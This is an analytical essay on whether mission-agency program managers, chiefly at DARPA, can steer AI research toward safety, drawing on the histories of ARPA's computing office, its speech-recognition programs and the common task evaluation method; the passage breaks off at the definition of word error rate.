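# Whether Mission-Agency Program Managers Can Steer AI Research Toward Safety

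## What a program manager does and what counts as steering a field

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the U.S. defense department, pays outside researchers to attempt technologies that the armed forces have not formally requested. It is a mission agency, a public body that funds research to serve a specific task, in this case defense, rather than science in general. The government founded it as ARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. It has no laboratories of its own. About a hundred program managers choose the technical problems, and universities, companies and government laboratories, which the agency calls performers, do the work under contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) gives the agency's 2021 funding as $3.5 billion, or roughly $35 million per manager.

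Admirers of the agency credit its program managers with the network that became the internet and with much else in modern computing. If they are right, a few officials with modest budgets can steer a field, which means causing researchers to pursue a technical direction they would otherwise have pursued later, less, or not at all.

Whether such officials could do this for AI safety became a practical question in July 2025, when the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan described the inner workings of frontier AI systems, the most capable general models of the day, as "poorly understood". DARPA then developed such a program, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of the sciences. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams seeking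 funding from the program, says that industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff, and that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community". The agency received nearly 130 responses to its request for information, according to the program's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, though an offer of funding and access to frontier-scale computing would probably attract many responses anyway.

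In a 2025 submission to the plan's drafters, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that how much money goes into AI research is a separate question from which kinds of research it funds. Companies already spend vastly more on AI than any agency could, but IFP said their pursuit of commercial applications had advanced capabilities without equivalent progress in interpretability, verification or robustness.

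AI Forge has three areas, which are interpretability, robustness and control. Interpretability is research into why an AI system behaves as it does, including what happens inside it. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Control covers techniques that make a system reliably carry out what people intend. Formal verification is machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, and it guarantees only what the specification covers. It has no heading in AI Forge and appears only in places, such as a call for "provably secure-by-construction sandboxes" to contain AI agents.

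### From idea to transition

DARPA program managers serve short terms. The agency's recruiting page, *What is a Program Manager?*, offers two years with a possible extension to four. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who managed a formal verification program there in the early 2010s, gave the maximum as six in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) and recalled that managers' badges show when their terms end. The agency estimates that a quarter of its managers leave each year. Fisher saw this turnover as an advantage because managers hurry and nobody stays long enough to build an empire. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service also see drawbacks. They say that the agency forgets what it has already tried and that, because managers recruit their successors, the jobs may circulate within one network of researchers.

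Applicants must arrive with an idea for a program, written to follow the Heilmeier catechism. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, drew up this set of eight questions, and as DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* explains, the agency still uses them to assess every proposed program. In paraphrase:

1. What is the program meant to achieve, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
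3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How much time does it need?
8. Which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

Fisher says a program manager must also explain why DARPA should be the one to get involved. This somewhat limits which AI safety work a manager can fund. A manager who wants to fund interpretability has to find a defense reason for it and name an exam to measure its success, which is awkward because researchers still argue about what a correct explanation of a model would be.

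A new manager typically needs one to six months to win approval for a first program. The manager spends much of that time talking with people in many disciplines to find out what is needed and what might be possible. The manager then has thirty minutes to pitch the program to the agency's Tech Council, made up of its office heads and top leadership, and thirty more to answer questions. If the council agrees, the manager writes a Broad Agency Announcement, the public call for proposals, and usually hosts a day for possible performers to ask about it. The announcement, which Fisher calls a "meta-grant proposal", sets out the goals, what each performer is to do and how the performers must work together.

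Designing the program gives a manager more influence than the money alone would. In the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, the former manager Joshua Elliott described a program to build AI that could coach small human teams. Elliott split it into technical areas. Some performers built the AI agents, others supplied the psychology and social science, and a single team built a testbed in a virtual game and ran all the evaluations. The manager therefore decided who would attempt the problem, what would count as solving it, and who would grade the results.

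Managers choose among the proposals with the help of a panel of government experts, and their office's leadership approves the choices. Managers set milestones before the work starts, then supervise it closely. Elliott's programs brought together as many as 200 people every six months and held working-group calls five times a week, and managers spent whole days at performers' sites. If a performer's approach stops looking promising, the manager can end it quickly and move the money elsewhere.

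Elliott's own example of a redirection came after four years and perhaps $10–12 million spent on older language-processing methods for extracting knowledge about causes. When large language models arrived, Elliott replaced those methods with a fine-tuned model, which did as well or better on the first pass. This was good management, but close to the reverse of steering, since the program was following a change in the field.

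Managers also don't have full control over their projects. The office director and DARPA's director must both agree to start or stop a project, and the control they exert has varied over the decades. Cheney and Van Atta write in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* that Congress and the White House had unusual influence over new programs from 1988 to about 1996, and that the director, Tony Tether, ran the agency with strong direction from the top from 2001 to 2008. The Good Science Project, in a history of the agency's working methods, found that the visions behind projects came sometimes from office directors and sometimes from managers.

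The final step is transition, in which an agency, a company or the wider field begins to use the results. DARPA has a ready customer with a large budget, the military, but Elliott described the work as "knocking on a thousand doors" and thought it called for a different skill from launching an idea. Funding for a project typically lasts three to five years. New managers inherit the existing programs and, as *The DARPA Model* explains, judge for themselves whether to continue them. A manager who wants a direction to last therefore needs to find another source of support for it before their term ends.

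### The contrast with peer review

Most academic scientists are used to a different system, in which researchers propose their own projects and other researchers grade them. The Congressional Research Service reports that program managers at NSF generally inherit existing programs, must use review panels, and choose mainly by the panels' rankings. DARPA's managers may consult peer reviewers but don't have to. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, cannot make an award without peer review, and it runs these reviews on a very large scale. Reed (2025), as acting director of its review center, reported that canceling some 370 review meetings in six weeks had held up more than 24,000 applications, which over 11,000 reviewers were due to assess.

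The difference has shrunk lately. After a 43-day government shutdown and large staff cuts, NSF changed its procedures so that its program officers could decide on awards and rejections faster. Monmouth University tells grant applicants that the new minimum is two reviewers, one of whom may work for NSF. It warns that having fewer reviewers reduces the protection that a variety of viewpoints gives a proposal. This concern is stronger at DARPA, where one person's misjudgment can shape a whole program.

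Even a quicker NSF officer mostly chooses among questions that researchers propose, while a DARPA manager writes the question. This difference probably matters more for steering than the number of reviewers.

### Where the model should work

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues define the "ARPA model" by its administrative flexibility and by program directors' authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively. They expect the model to suit mission-oriented research on technologies at the start of an "S-curve", in an inefficient innovation system. Fuchs had earlier interviewed people around DARPA's microelectronics office about how its managers worked once industry led the field.

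An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then steep, then slow again as the approach nears its limits. Early on, returns are too uncertain for most investors, but a capable official with a few million dollars may be able to show that faster progress is possible. Higher up the curve, the technology attracts funding without an official's help. An innovation system is inefficient, roughly, when promising ideas don't reach the people who could develop them, or when none of those people would capture enough of the benefit to justify the work.

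AI safety seems to meet these conditions in part. National security supplies a mission. Interpretability looks young enough, and IFP thought it might be near "meaningful theoretical breakthroughs". Formal verification is older but has been laborious. Engineers needed five years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. On inefficiency, IFP's *How DARPA Can Proactively Shape Emerging Technologies* (2023) argued that competing AI companies may invest too little in protecting their models against attack, and may keep what they learn private to preserve an advantage. This account of a market failure is plausible, but it comes from advocates of public funding and doesn't measure the shortfall.

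The same document gives the main reasons for doubt. Much of the leading research now happens inside companies, where funding agencies cannot see it, and software is so easy to copy that an agency has little control over where it spreads. Private money has also made government prizes less attractive. Azoulay and colleagues' conditions concern the state of a technology and the system around it. Even when the technology is young and the system works badly, an agency may be unable to influence the field if the key people do not need the agency's money.

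### Five tests of steering

A program can spend its budget, meet its milestones and produce many conference papers without steering anyone's research. Five questions are a better test of steering.

1. Would the work have happened anyway? What would have happened without the program is the counterfactual, and nobody observes it directly. The usual evidence is indirect: whether other funders had turned the idea down, or whether similar groups without the money went the same way.
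2. Did the work last after the money ended? Performers do what their contracts require. Their choice of problem a few years later is better evidence of what they think worth doing.
3. Did researchers whom the program never paid take it up? A manager can buy the time of twenty teams, but a field contains many more people than that, and they move only if the problem, the data or the early results attract them.
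4. Did leading systems adopt the results? In AI this means methods that companies use when they train, test or deploy frontier models. A healthy academic specialty that no developer draws on would make those models no safer.
5. Did the direction change, or only the volume? If papers on interpretability double while all AI papers double too, the field has grown and its direction has stayed the same. Researchers can also put a new label on old work to suit a call for proposals.

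The stealth aircraft shows how hard it is to judge what would have happened without DARPA, even in a celebrated case. As Cheney and Van Atta tell it, a Pentagon official suggested in 1974 a combat plane that radar could barely detect. The Air Force saw limited value in the idea and supported it only after being promised that the money would not come from its existing programs, especially the F-16. DARPA paid for studies and then for a prototype, which flew in 1977, and the first operational plane followed in 1981. Because the Air Force was so reluctant, the plane would probably have arrived later without DARPA. But Lockheed, which built the prototype, was not among the companies first invited, and it asked to join without pay. This suggests that industry already had much of the technical talent and interest but lacked a buyer. A manager in that position steers by creating demand, and it is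 much less clear whether this works on companies that already have eager customers.

### The trouble with famous successes

Stealth is also an example people retell because it worked. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Adam Russell, who helped set up a health agency modeled on DARPA, names the ARPAnet, GPS and self-driving vehicles as examples "everyone trots out". People cite J. C. R. Licklider's computing office of the 1960s in a similar way. Reasoning from such cases alone is survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by its visible successes. The managers behind these successes had freedom, short terms and ambitious goals, but so did many managers whose programs came to nothing, so those features cannot explain the difference.

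Cheney and Van Atta acknowledge the limits of their study of nine programs. DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures, people talk more readily about publicized programs, and in most cases the study relied on a single interview. The sample was not random, and they decline to generalize from it to the whole agency.

Failures are on record too. The Congressional Research Service lists research into telepathy for espionage, a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, a hypersonic vehicle that exploded nine minutes into a thirty-minute test flight in 2011, and a rocket-launch contest that closed in 2020 without a winner. These failures are well known, but lists are most likely to omit a program that finished on schedule and delivered its reports without changing what researchers worked on. Elliott told Statecraft that very few programs fail completely, since even those that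 miss their goals often advance a field in some other way. That may be true, but it is a former manager's impression, and almost any program would meet such a loose standard.

If the agency has a hundred program managers and a quarter of them leave and are replaced each year, more than 600 will have worked there over twenty-five years, each hired to start a new program. The well-known cases number a few dozen at most. They can show how a manager steered a field, but they are close to useless for estimating how often that happens.

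## ARPA's computing office, 1962–1977

J. C. R. Licklider's office is one of the best documented of the famous cases, and historians still disagree about how far it set the direction of computing. ARPA opened the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), whose name DARPA revived in 2026, because the Kennedy administration wanted better command and control, the systems commanders use to gather information and direct forces. Licklider, a psychologist, became its first director in October 1962 and brought a broader plan. His 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis* had argued that for a long time the main intellectual advances would come from people and computers working closely together. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, spent most of his time on missile defense and largely left Licklider alone.

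### How the directors spent the money

ARPA's computing office had a budget that was small by Pentagon standards but large for computing research. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a review of federal support for computing, gives the budget as $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. By 1970 the office paid for most of the defense department's basic research in computing and about half of its applied research. Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* puts the department's share in the early 1970s at over half of all federal basic research in computing and as much as 80 percent of applied research. Multiplying these shares suggests that the office supplied at least a quarter of federal funding for basic computing research and perhaps 40 percent for applied research.

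These shares cover only government spending. According to Flamm's figures, computer manufacturers were paying for about two-thirds of their own research and development by the mid-1960s. The office's influence was mainly in universities, which had few other ways to get expensive machines.

Licklider looked for people before projects. "I was just deliberately trying to get the best people I could find," he recalled in an interview that appears in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*. ARPA often approached researchers itself. Edward Feigenbaum, later a leading AI researcher, told Aspray (1989) in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* that ARPA recruited him in 1964 to work on a computer system at Berkeley. A year later he moved to Stanford, where ARPA funded his AI research.

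The office did not use peer review, and a manager's idea needed only the usual approvals from the heads of the office and the agency. Contracts often ran for several years, long enough to support a graduate student through a doctorate. Robert Taylor, the third director, could not remember ever funding a lone researcher. He reasoned that lone researchers could find support in many places, so the office funded teams that other agencies would not. This was a sensible way to use the money, because the office considered what would happen without its funding before it considered how good the work was.

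Most of the money went to a few universities, above all MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), an older military funder, often gave a promising researcher a small contract first, and ARPA then paid for the larger project. Contractors met every year to present and debate their results, and graduate students had their own conferences. Funders and researchers were closely connected. Licklider had taught at MIT, sent it a lot of money, and later returned to its faculty and ran the largest project he had funded there. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh remarks that this might seem too cozy today, but he calls the office's early record spectacular.

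Each director chose the next. Licklider picked Ivan Sutherland, who was 26 and had written Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a screen with a light pen. Sutherland picked Taylor, a program officer at NASA, and Taylor brought in Lawrence Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, who became director in 1969. The National Research Council credits this custom with sustaining a coherent vision for a decade.

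*J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) shows that each director changed the office's agenda. Licklider favored sharing large computers, Sutherland moved toward graphics and hardware, and Taylor started a network. Sutherland even rejected the central idea of Licklider's essay, because he expected that machines would in time prove theorems and deal with the outside world by themselves, leaving the human partner little to do.

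### Time-sharing

Most computer users in 1960 relied on batch processing. They punched a program onto cards, left the cards at a computer center, and came back hours or days later for a printout. Time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from their own terminals. The computer switched between their programs so quickly that nobody noticed the wait.

The economic argument for time-sharing rested on Grosch's law, a rule of thumb that a mainframe's power rose with the square of its cost. Ten users who pooled the money for ten small machines could instead buy one machine a hundred times as powerful as any one of them. Each user would then have ten times as much power as before, minus what switching between users consumed.

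Researchers had working time-sharing systems before the office existed. AI pioneer John McCarthy proposed time-sharing in an MIT memo in 1959, and MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System ran from 1961, with a grant from the National Science Foundation. Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the consulting firm where Licklider worked before joining ARPA, developed a system for two users and then five. Licklider had described time-sharing in an unpublished paper in 1957.

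Licklider then put most of his first budget behind time-sharing. Eight of the first nine organizations the office funded in 1963 had work related to it. This was an odd choice given his brief. ARPA had commissioned a study of command and control in 1961, and its list of promising research covered programming methods, communication between people and machines, the understanding of processes such as pattern recognition and learning, and more dependable hardware, but not time-sharing. As Kita points out, early shared systems could not support heavy use of graphic displays, which commanders would need. Licklider defended the choice on grounds of cost, although he had written in 1962 that cost mattered less in critical military systems. Kita argues that Licklider chose time-sharing because he had wanted "thinking centers" since before he came to the Pentagon. These were shared stores of information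 and programs that many people could use at once.

The largest award founded Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Its staff began with the existing MIT system, which served 24 terminals across the campus in 1964 and eventually had 160, with 30 usable at once. In 1965 they started on a much more ambitious successor, Multics, with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. They finished it in 1969, and it eventually supported 1,000 terminals, with 300 usable at once.

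Time-sharing met resistance from several sides. Wesley Clark, who designed Lincoln Laboratory's TX-2 computer, had argued against it at MIT in 1960 because he thought people should work directly with a machine that had a good display. IBM was unwilling to modify its computers for Multics, so MIT turned to General Electric. Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, had asked for money to build an interactive workstation around a local computer. Licklider told him to connect a display to a shared machine in Santa Monica instead, and Engelbart later described the first year as very unproductive. He went on to demonstrate the mouse and on-screen windows in 1968, with money from ARPA and NASA. Licklider had steered Engelbart's work, but this seems to have delayed the kind of computing Licklider most wanted.

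Early results from Project MAC persuaded IBM and other manufacturers that they had to offer time-sharing, according to the National Research Council. By 1967, twenty firms were competing to sell it as a service, and by the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe included it. Bell Laboratories left the Multics project in 1969, and two Bell researchers who were tired of its complexity wrote the much simpler Unix.

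It is hard to say how much time-sharing depended on ARPA. BBN opened a commercial time-sharing service in 1963, the year Project MAC began, and most manufacturers had announced time-sharing systems by 1965, when the office's own large systems were still unwieldy and full of problems. *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* (Norberg 1997), which summarizes Norberg and Judy O'Neill's history of the office, lists time-sharing among the cases in which researchers with the office's money "joined in a development and stimulated rapid change". That seems right. Time-sharing was coming anyway, but the office probably brought it forward by a few years and made it more ambitious.

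### The ARPANET

Engineers had already connected computers over long distances for air defense and airline reservations. Each of these networks did one job and usually linked machines of the same kind. Licklider imagined something less specialized. His 1960 essay mentions a network of thinking centers, and in April 1963 he sent his contractors a memo addressed to the "Members and Affiliates of the Intergalactic Computer Network". It described at length how a psychologist might one day use programs and data on distant machines. Licklider started no networking project, but Sutherland later paid for an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles. The main technical idea, packet switching, came from outside the office. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies in Britain had separately worked out this method, in which a network cuts messages into small blocks and sends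 each one by whatever route is free.

Taylor began the project that became the ARPANET after taking over in 1966. By then critics were publicly questioning the merits of time-sharing, and small computers offered an alternative. Taylor answered that a shared machine also created a community of users, and that a network could join such communities. The office proposed an experiment between two of its most distant contractors, Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts and the System Development Corporation in California, and asked Roberts to run it. Roberts refused because computer graphics interested him more, and he joined the office only under pressure.

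At ARPA, Roberts planned a distributed network, whereas Licklider had imagined large central systems with users attached. BBN built the network, called the ARPANET, under a large contract. It had four nodes in 1970 and 23 a year later, and the office demonstrated it publicly in Washington in 1972. That year, the ARPANET and ILLIAC IV, an experimental parallel supercomputer, together took up a significant part of the office's budget. Roberts left in 1973 for Telenet, a new company that sold packet switching commercially. Robert Kahn, who had worked on the network at BBN and became a program manager in 1972, then designed a protocol with Vinton Cerf for joining separate networks. They published it in 1974, and it became the basis of the internet.

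The evidence of steering is better for the ARPANET than for time-sharing. Norberg writes that people inside the office designed the network and that their direct management was the key to its success. They also overcame the reluctance of the man they wanted to lead it. Baran and Davies had each arrived at packet switching without ARPA, so somebody would very likely have built such a network before long, though it might have looked quite different. The National Research Council argues that the ARPANET's early users, who shared standards and published openly, gave the internet's protocol a lead over competing approaches. A telephone company or a computer manufacturer would have had less reason to build a network open to everyone's machines.

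### AI laboratories, departments and graduates

AI began without ARPA funding. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. The Air Force, through RAND, paid for nearly all of the work on Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw that proved theorems in logic. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky set up their AI project with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch. IBM had supported the field early on, but around 1960 an internal report strongly advised against broad support for it.

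The office funded this work on a larger scale. Project MAC set aside about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget for AI, with few specific objectives. Stanford became another main center after McCarthy moved there in 1963, and a larger allocation in 1965 paid for better computers and five team projects. The Stanford Research Institute opened a center in 1966 and built a mobile robot called Shakey. Newell wrote in 1984 that nothing of the kind "had been in our wildest imaginings". The National Research Council found that the agency provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM repeats an estimate that the agency spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined.

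The office's largest effect on what researchers did may have been to expand AI research. A leading company had looked at the field and pulled back, and the remaining military grants were modest, so without ARPA, AI would probably have stayed a set of small projects for years longer. The concentration of money may also have narrowed the field. The founders of the three main laboratories all favored programs that manipulated symbols according to logical rules, and the office put most of the field's money in the hands of people who already had this preference. The Navy supported Frank Rosenblatt's work on early neural networks, the ancestors of today's AI models.

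Computer science as a whole grew fast over the same period. The National Research Council counts 6 university departments of computer science and engineering in 1965, 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995. American universities awarded 19 doctorates in the subject in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995. From 1973 on, federal agencies funded roughly 70 percent of university research in computer science.

ARPA was responsible for only part of this growth. The National Science Foundation had committed $66 million to university computing centers by 1970 and another $12.3 million to training and courses between 1968 and 1970, and a booming computer industry was hiring graduates. ARPA's contribution was concentrated in a few places, and its style of funding did little to help those it trained continue the same research at other universities. They still left for companies and other campuses, and took the methods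 with them. The National Research Council thinks their moves spread ARPA's ideas faster and more widely, perhaps unintentionally.

### Who set the direction

Norberg credits the managers, who in his account "conceptualized, designed, organized, funded and monitored projects". The National Research Council draws on the same history and says the office affected computing in the 1960s more than any other government agency did. It also says the office was managed with a light touch, and quotes Sutherland's view that good research comes "from the researchers themselves rather than from the outside".

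Sutherland's remark fits the record better on where the ideas came from. Researchers had built shared computers, proved theorems by machine, drawn on screens and worked out packet switching before the office spent large sums on any of these. Licklider did not claim much credit for himself either. He remarks in the Computer History Museum's *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) interview* that most innovations have to wait for other innovations to become ready.

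A manager can steer a field without inventing anything by choosing which of several open directions to fund. The best evidence that Licklider did this is that his choice of groups to fund departed from the study ARPA had commissioned. A director who had followed the study closely would have put more money into displays and hardware, as Sutherland did two years later. Charles Herzfeld, who ran ARPA in the mid-1960s, said in an interview published in Telepolis that networking, graphics and time-sharing "were in the air, and we saw to it that they would happen".

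Licklider, Sutherland and Roberts had all done research in the areas they later funded as managers of IPTO, ARPA's computing office. They knew which ideas were ready and whom to call, and their contractors trusted their judgment. Newell said that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves" and that the other ARPA offices he knew of were not like this. When such a manager picks a direction, it is nearly impossible to separate the manager's choice from the research community's.

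Much of the testimony about the office comes from people it paid or employed. The National Research Council says its chapter on AI relies largely on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI centers, and makes little use of original records. Kita worked from Licklider's own papers and reaches a more mixed verdict, finding that the directors disagreed with one another and that some of their choices held research back.

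### When the managers lost their autonomy

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the defense department from funding research that had no "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function. Congress soon softened the rule and later dropped it. Some program managers expected to satisfy the rule just by rewriting their project descriptions, and often they did. The amendment and the mood behind it still pushed military research toward shorter-term work. Also in 1969, Roberts gave AI a formal program with its own budget line, which also brought closer scrutiny and more demands for interim reports.

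Licklider encountered the new conditions when he returned as the office's director in January 1974. In a recollection that Telepolis reproduces, he said he found "much less opportunity to initiate things". ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, did not consider anything a proposal unless it had milestones. Licklider admired the ideas in a Stanford proposal that had no milestones, but the researchers had to restructure it completely. Years later, Les Earnest objected to such demands, saying "there's no way to schedule discoveries". Licklider also proposed a program on the use of computers in management but could not get it approved.

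George Heilmeier, whose list of questions DARPA still asks about every proposed program, took over the agency in January 1975. He was a device physicist from industry, and he told an interviewer for DARPA (2007) that the Pentagon in those years wanted results that could affect national security. He pressed Licklider to show what AI research did for defense. On 2 April 1975, Licklider wrote to his researchers that the agency's leadership was coming to "devalue basic research" in favor of quick solutions to the military's immediate problems. Licklider left that year, and the custom of the office's directors naming their successors ended. Heilmeier gave the job to David Russell, an Army colonel he felt he could work with.

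Heilmeier asked a group of outside scientific advisers to examine the whole field of AI. According to Marvin Denicoff, who funded computer science at ONR, Heilmeier wanted to eliminate the field and settled for ending the speech-understanding program. Denicoff was an ally of the researchers, so he may have overstated Heilmeier's intentions. Licklider later blamed himself in part. He thought Heilmeier had wanted to understand AI the way a physicist understands a device, and that a more patient office director might have won him over.

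The National Research Council reports that funding for AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, although a shift away from robotics hurt the Stanford Research Institute. The larger change was in the kind of work. The defense department classes basic research as 6.1 and exploratory development, a more applied stage, as 6.2. The office's early computing research was all 6.1, but by the early 1970s more than half of its budget was 6.2. Most of the budget's growth after 1971 was also in 6.2, and much of the basic research passed to the National Science Foundation.

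AI kept growing during the years that popular histories often call an "AI winter". Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that the main professional group for AI had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. He suspects that the cuts fell mainly on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. Society membership is a loose measure of research, but the increase suggests that people whom ARPA had never paid were taking up the subject, and that the research direction outlasted the conditions that had produced it.

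Some in the agency also saw the turn to applications as a natural next step, since a decade of basic research had produced ideas worth trying on a large scale. Managers could still start ambitious work if it had a foreseeable military use. Kahn and Cerf developed their protocol in these years, and it was easy to justify because the defense department needed to connect its own research networks.

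## DARPA's speech and language programs, 1971 to the 2000s

The speech-understanding program that Heilmeier ended had met its main numerical targets. About ten years later DARPA returned to the problem with many of the same laboratories, and this second effort lasted for decades. Computers were much faster by then, which complicates the comparison. But DARPA's managers had also changed how they measured progress, and participants give that change much of the credit.

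### The Speech Understanding Research program

Lawrence Roberts started the program in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its chair, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had published a letter in 1969 deriding speech researchers as mad inventors and untrustworthy engineers. According to Roberts, Pierce said nobody could make a computer understand human speech.

Roberts wanted a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that could understand anyone. In Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), Bill Woods of BBN describes how this goal shrank. A group of experts considered whether they could build such a system in three years if it had to work in real time and with background noise. After a couple of days they said they couldn't, but that the project would be worth the risk with five years and more reasonable objectives.

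The group, which included Allen Newell and J. C. R. Licklider, proposed specific targets. As Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, and the National Research Council describe them, the system had to:

- accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from several speakers in a quiet room;
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a restricted subject;
- misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences, though it could mishear individual words;
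- take no more than a few times as long as the speaker had, on a computer performing 100 million instructions per second.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended a second five-year program to follow. The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, BBN, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the System Development Corporation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

At Carnegie Mellon, Raj Reddy's group built a series of systems and treated the early ones as disposable. Reddy estimated that a designer's choices allowed between a million and a hundred million possible systems. Because these choices interacted, the group could judge an idea only inside a complete working system. Hearsay-I, from 1972, got 45 percent of words wrong on average across a range of tasks. Dragon, from 1974, was more accurate but five to ten times slower. James Baker, who wrote Dragon, used a hidden Markov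 model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states. Each state has some probability of leading to the next and of producing a particular sound, and the program looks for the most probable chain.

Harpy, which the group demonstrated in September 1976, combined features of both. It compiled every sentence its grammar allowed into one large network and searched only the most promising paths. On a document-retrieval task with 1,011 words, Harpy got 3 percent of words wrong and misunderstood 5 percent of sentences, half the permitted rate. It also ran about ten times faster than the targets required. Reddy said this was one of the few times a five-year prediction in AI had come true on time and within budget.

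The other contractors did less well. BBN's system understood about half of its test sentences, and nobody tested the one SRI and the System Development Corporation built together.

The National Research Council found that the program had begun without a full plan for testing the systems. Teams used different subjects and grammars, which made their scores hard to compare. Harpy answered requests for documents, while BBN's system dealt with a travel budget. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II misunderstood 16 percent of sentences with Harpy's simple grammar but 26 percent with a more complex one. Harpy met the target partly because the target let its designers restrict what people could say. Some researchers, including managers at DARPA, concluded that the program had failed.

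DARPA ended the program without funding the planned second stage. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". Heilmeier's demand for military results, described above, also weighed against continuing. The disputed test may have mattered less than either. A better test might have made the program easier to defend, but its funding was in doubt well before Harpy's demonstration. In November 1975, ten months earlier, Major Carlstrom of ARPA's computing office told the workshop that the program would end in another year and that funding at the same level would probably be hard to get.

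### The restart and the common task

DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) credit the restart to Charles Wayne, a program manager who emphasized evaluation. They say that only a program with that emphasis could have won funding in America at the time.

The dates do not fit this account neatly. An abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) dates DARPA's use of formal evaluations to 1987, but AI Magazine (2020) gives Wayne's terms at the agency as 1988 to 1992 and 2001 to 2005. Wayne may have been involved earlier from elsewhere in government, or later accounts may credit one person with the work of several. The National Research Council writes that managers and researchers agreed on the evaluation methods together because of the controversy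 over the earlier tests. But Wayne certainly ran the programs while the method became established, and Wayne's short description of them from that period, *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, stresses "objective performance evaluation".

Researchers working on written language had no such method in 1988. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, the report of a meeting that December, says they had little agreement about training or test data. Even groups that tried to evaluate their own work could often only compare a system with its earlier version.

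The approach that DARPA adopted is called the common task method. All teams work on one problem with shared data and an agreed score. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, sets out how it worked:

1. The organizers consult researchers, then publish a detailed definition of the task and a plan for evaluating it before the work begins.
2. Every team receives the same training data, along with a development set on which to check its progress.
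3. The organizers hold back a second test set, which no team sees until the formal evaluation.
4. A program computes the score automatically. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency with no system of its own in the contest, writes this program and publishes it at the start.
5. NIST runs the evaluation at regular intervals, and the teams then meet. Each must explain its methods to the sponsor and to the other teams when the results come out.

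The winners of each round had to explain their methods, so the other teams could copy the best idea before the next round. With only a ranking, the losing teams would have known that they were behind, but not why. The National Research Council found that participants rapidly adopted the most successful techniques.

Some engineers who shared Pierce's view objected to the method because they thought measurement could not make an impossible project work. Researchers complained that the method was like "being in first grade again", with someone telling them exactly what to do and then testing them over and over. But the scoring program was public and needed no human judges, so a team could run it on its own development data. Liberman recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

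Other groups joined DARPA's evaluations without its funding. Weinstein (1994), in *Overview of the 1994 ARPA Human Language Technology Workshop*, reported that 16 of the 19 participants in a recent machine-translation evaluation were volunteers without agency support. AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI took part in the speech evaluations. Their unpaid participation is good evidence that DARPA steered research. They probably came to get the data, compare results and hear how others had done the work.

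The method also outlasted the managers who had set it up. Wayne's first term ended in 1992, and by 1994 George Doddington was running the language program in much the same way. The Linguistic Data Consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania, opened in 1992 because researchers could not get enough shareable data, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022). NIST's *Past Projects* lists evaluations for a series of DARPA language programs, the latest of which ended in 2025. Two permanent institutions held the data and the tests, so a new manager could continue the work without persuading the field again.

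### How the score works

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate. An evaluator lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the words that the system replaced, inserted or left out. The rate is the total number of errors divided by the number of words in the correct transcript:

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the transcript

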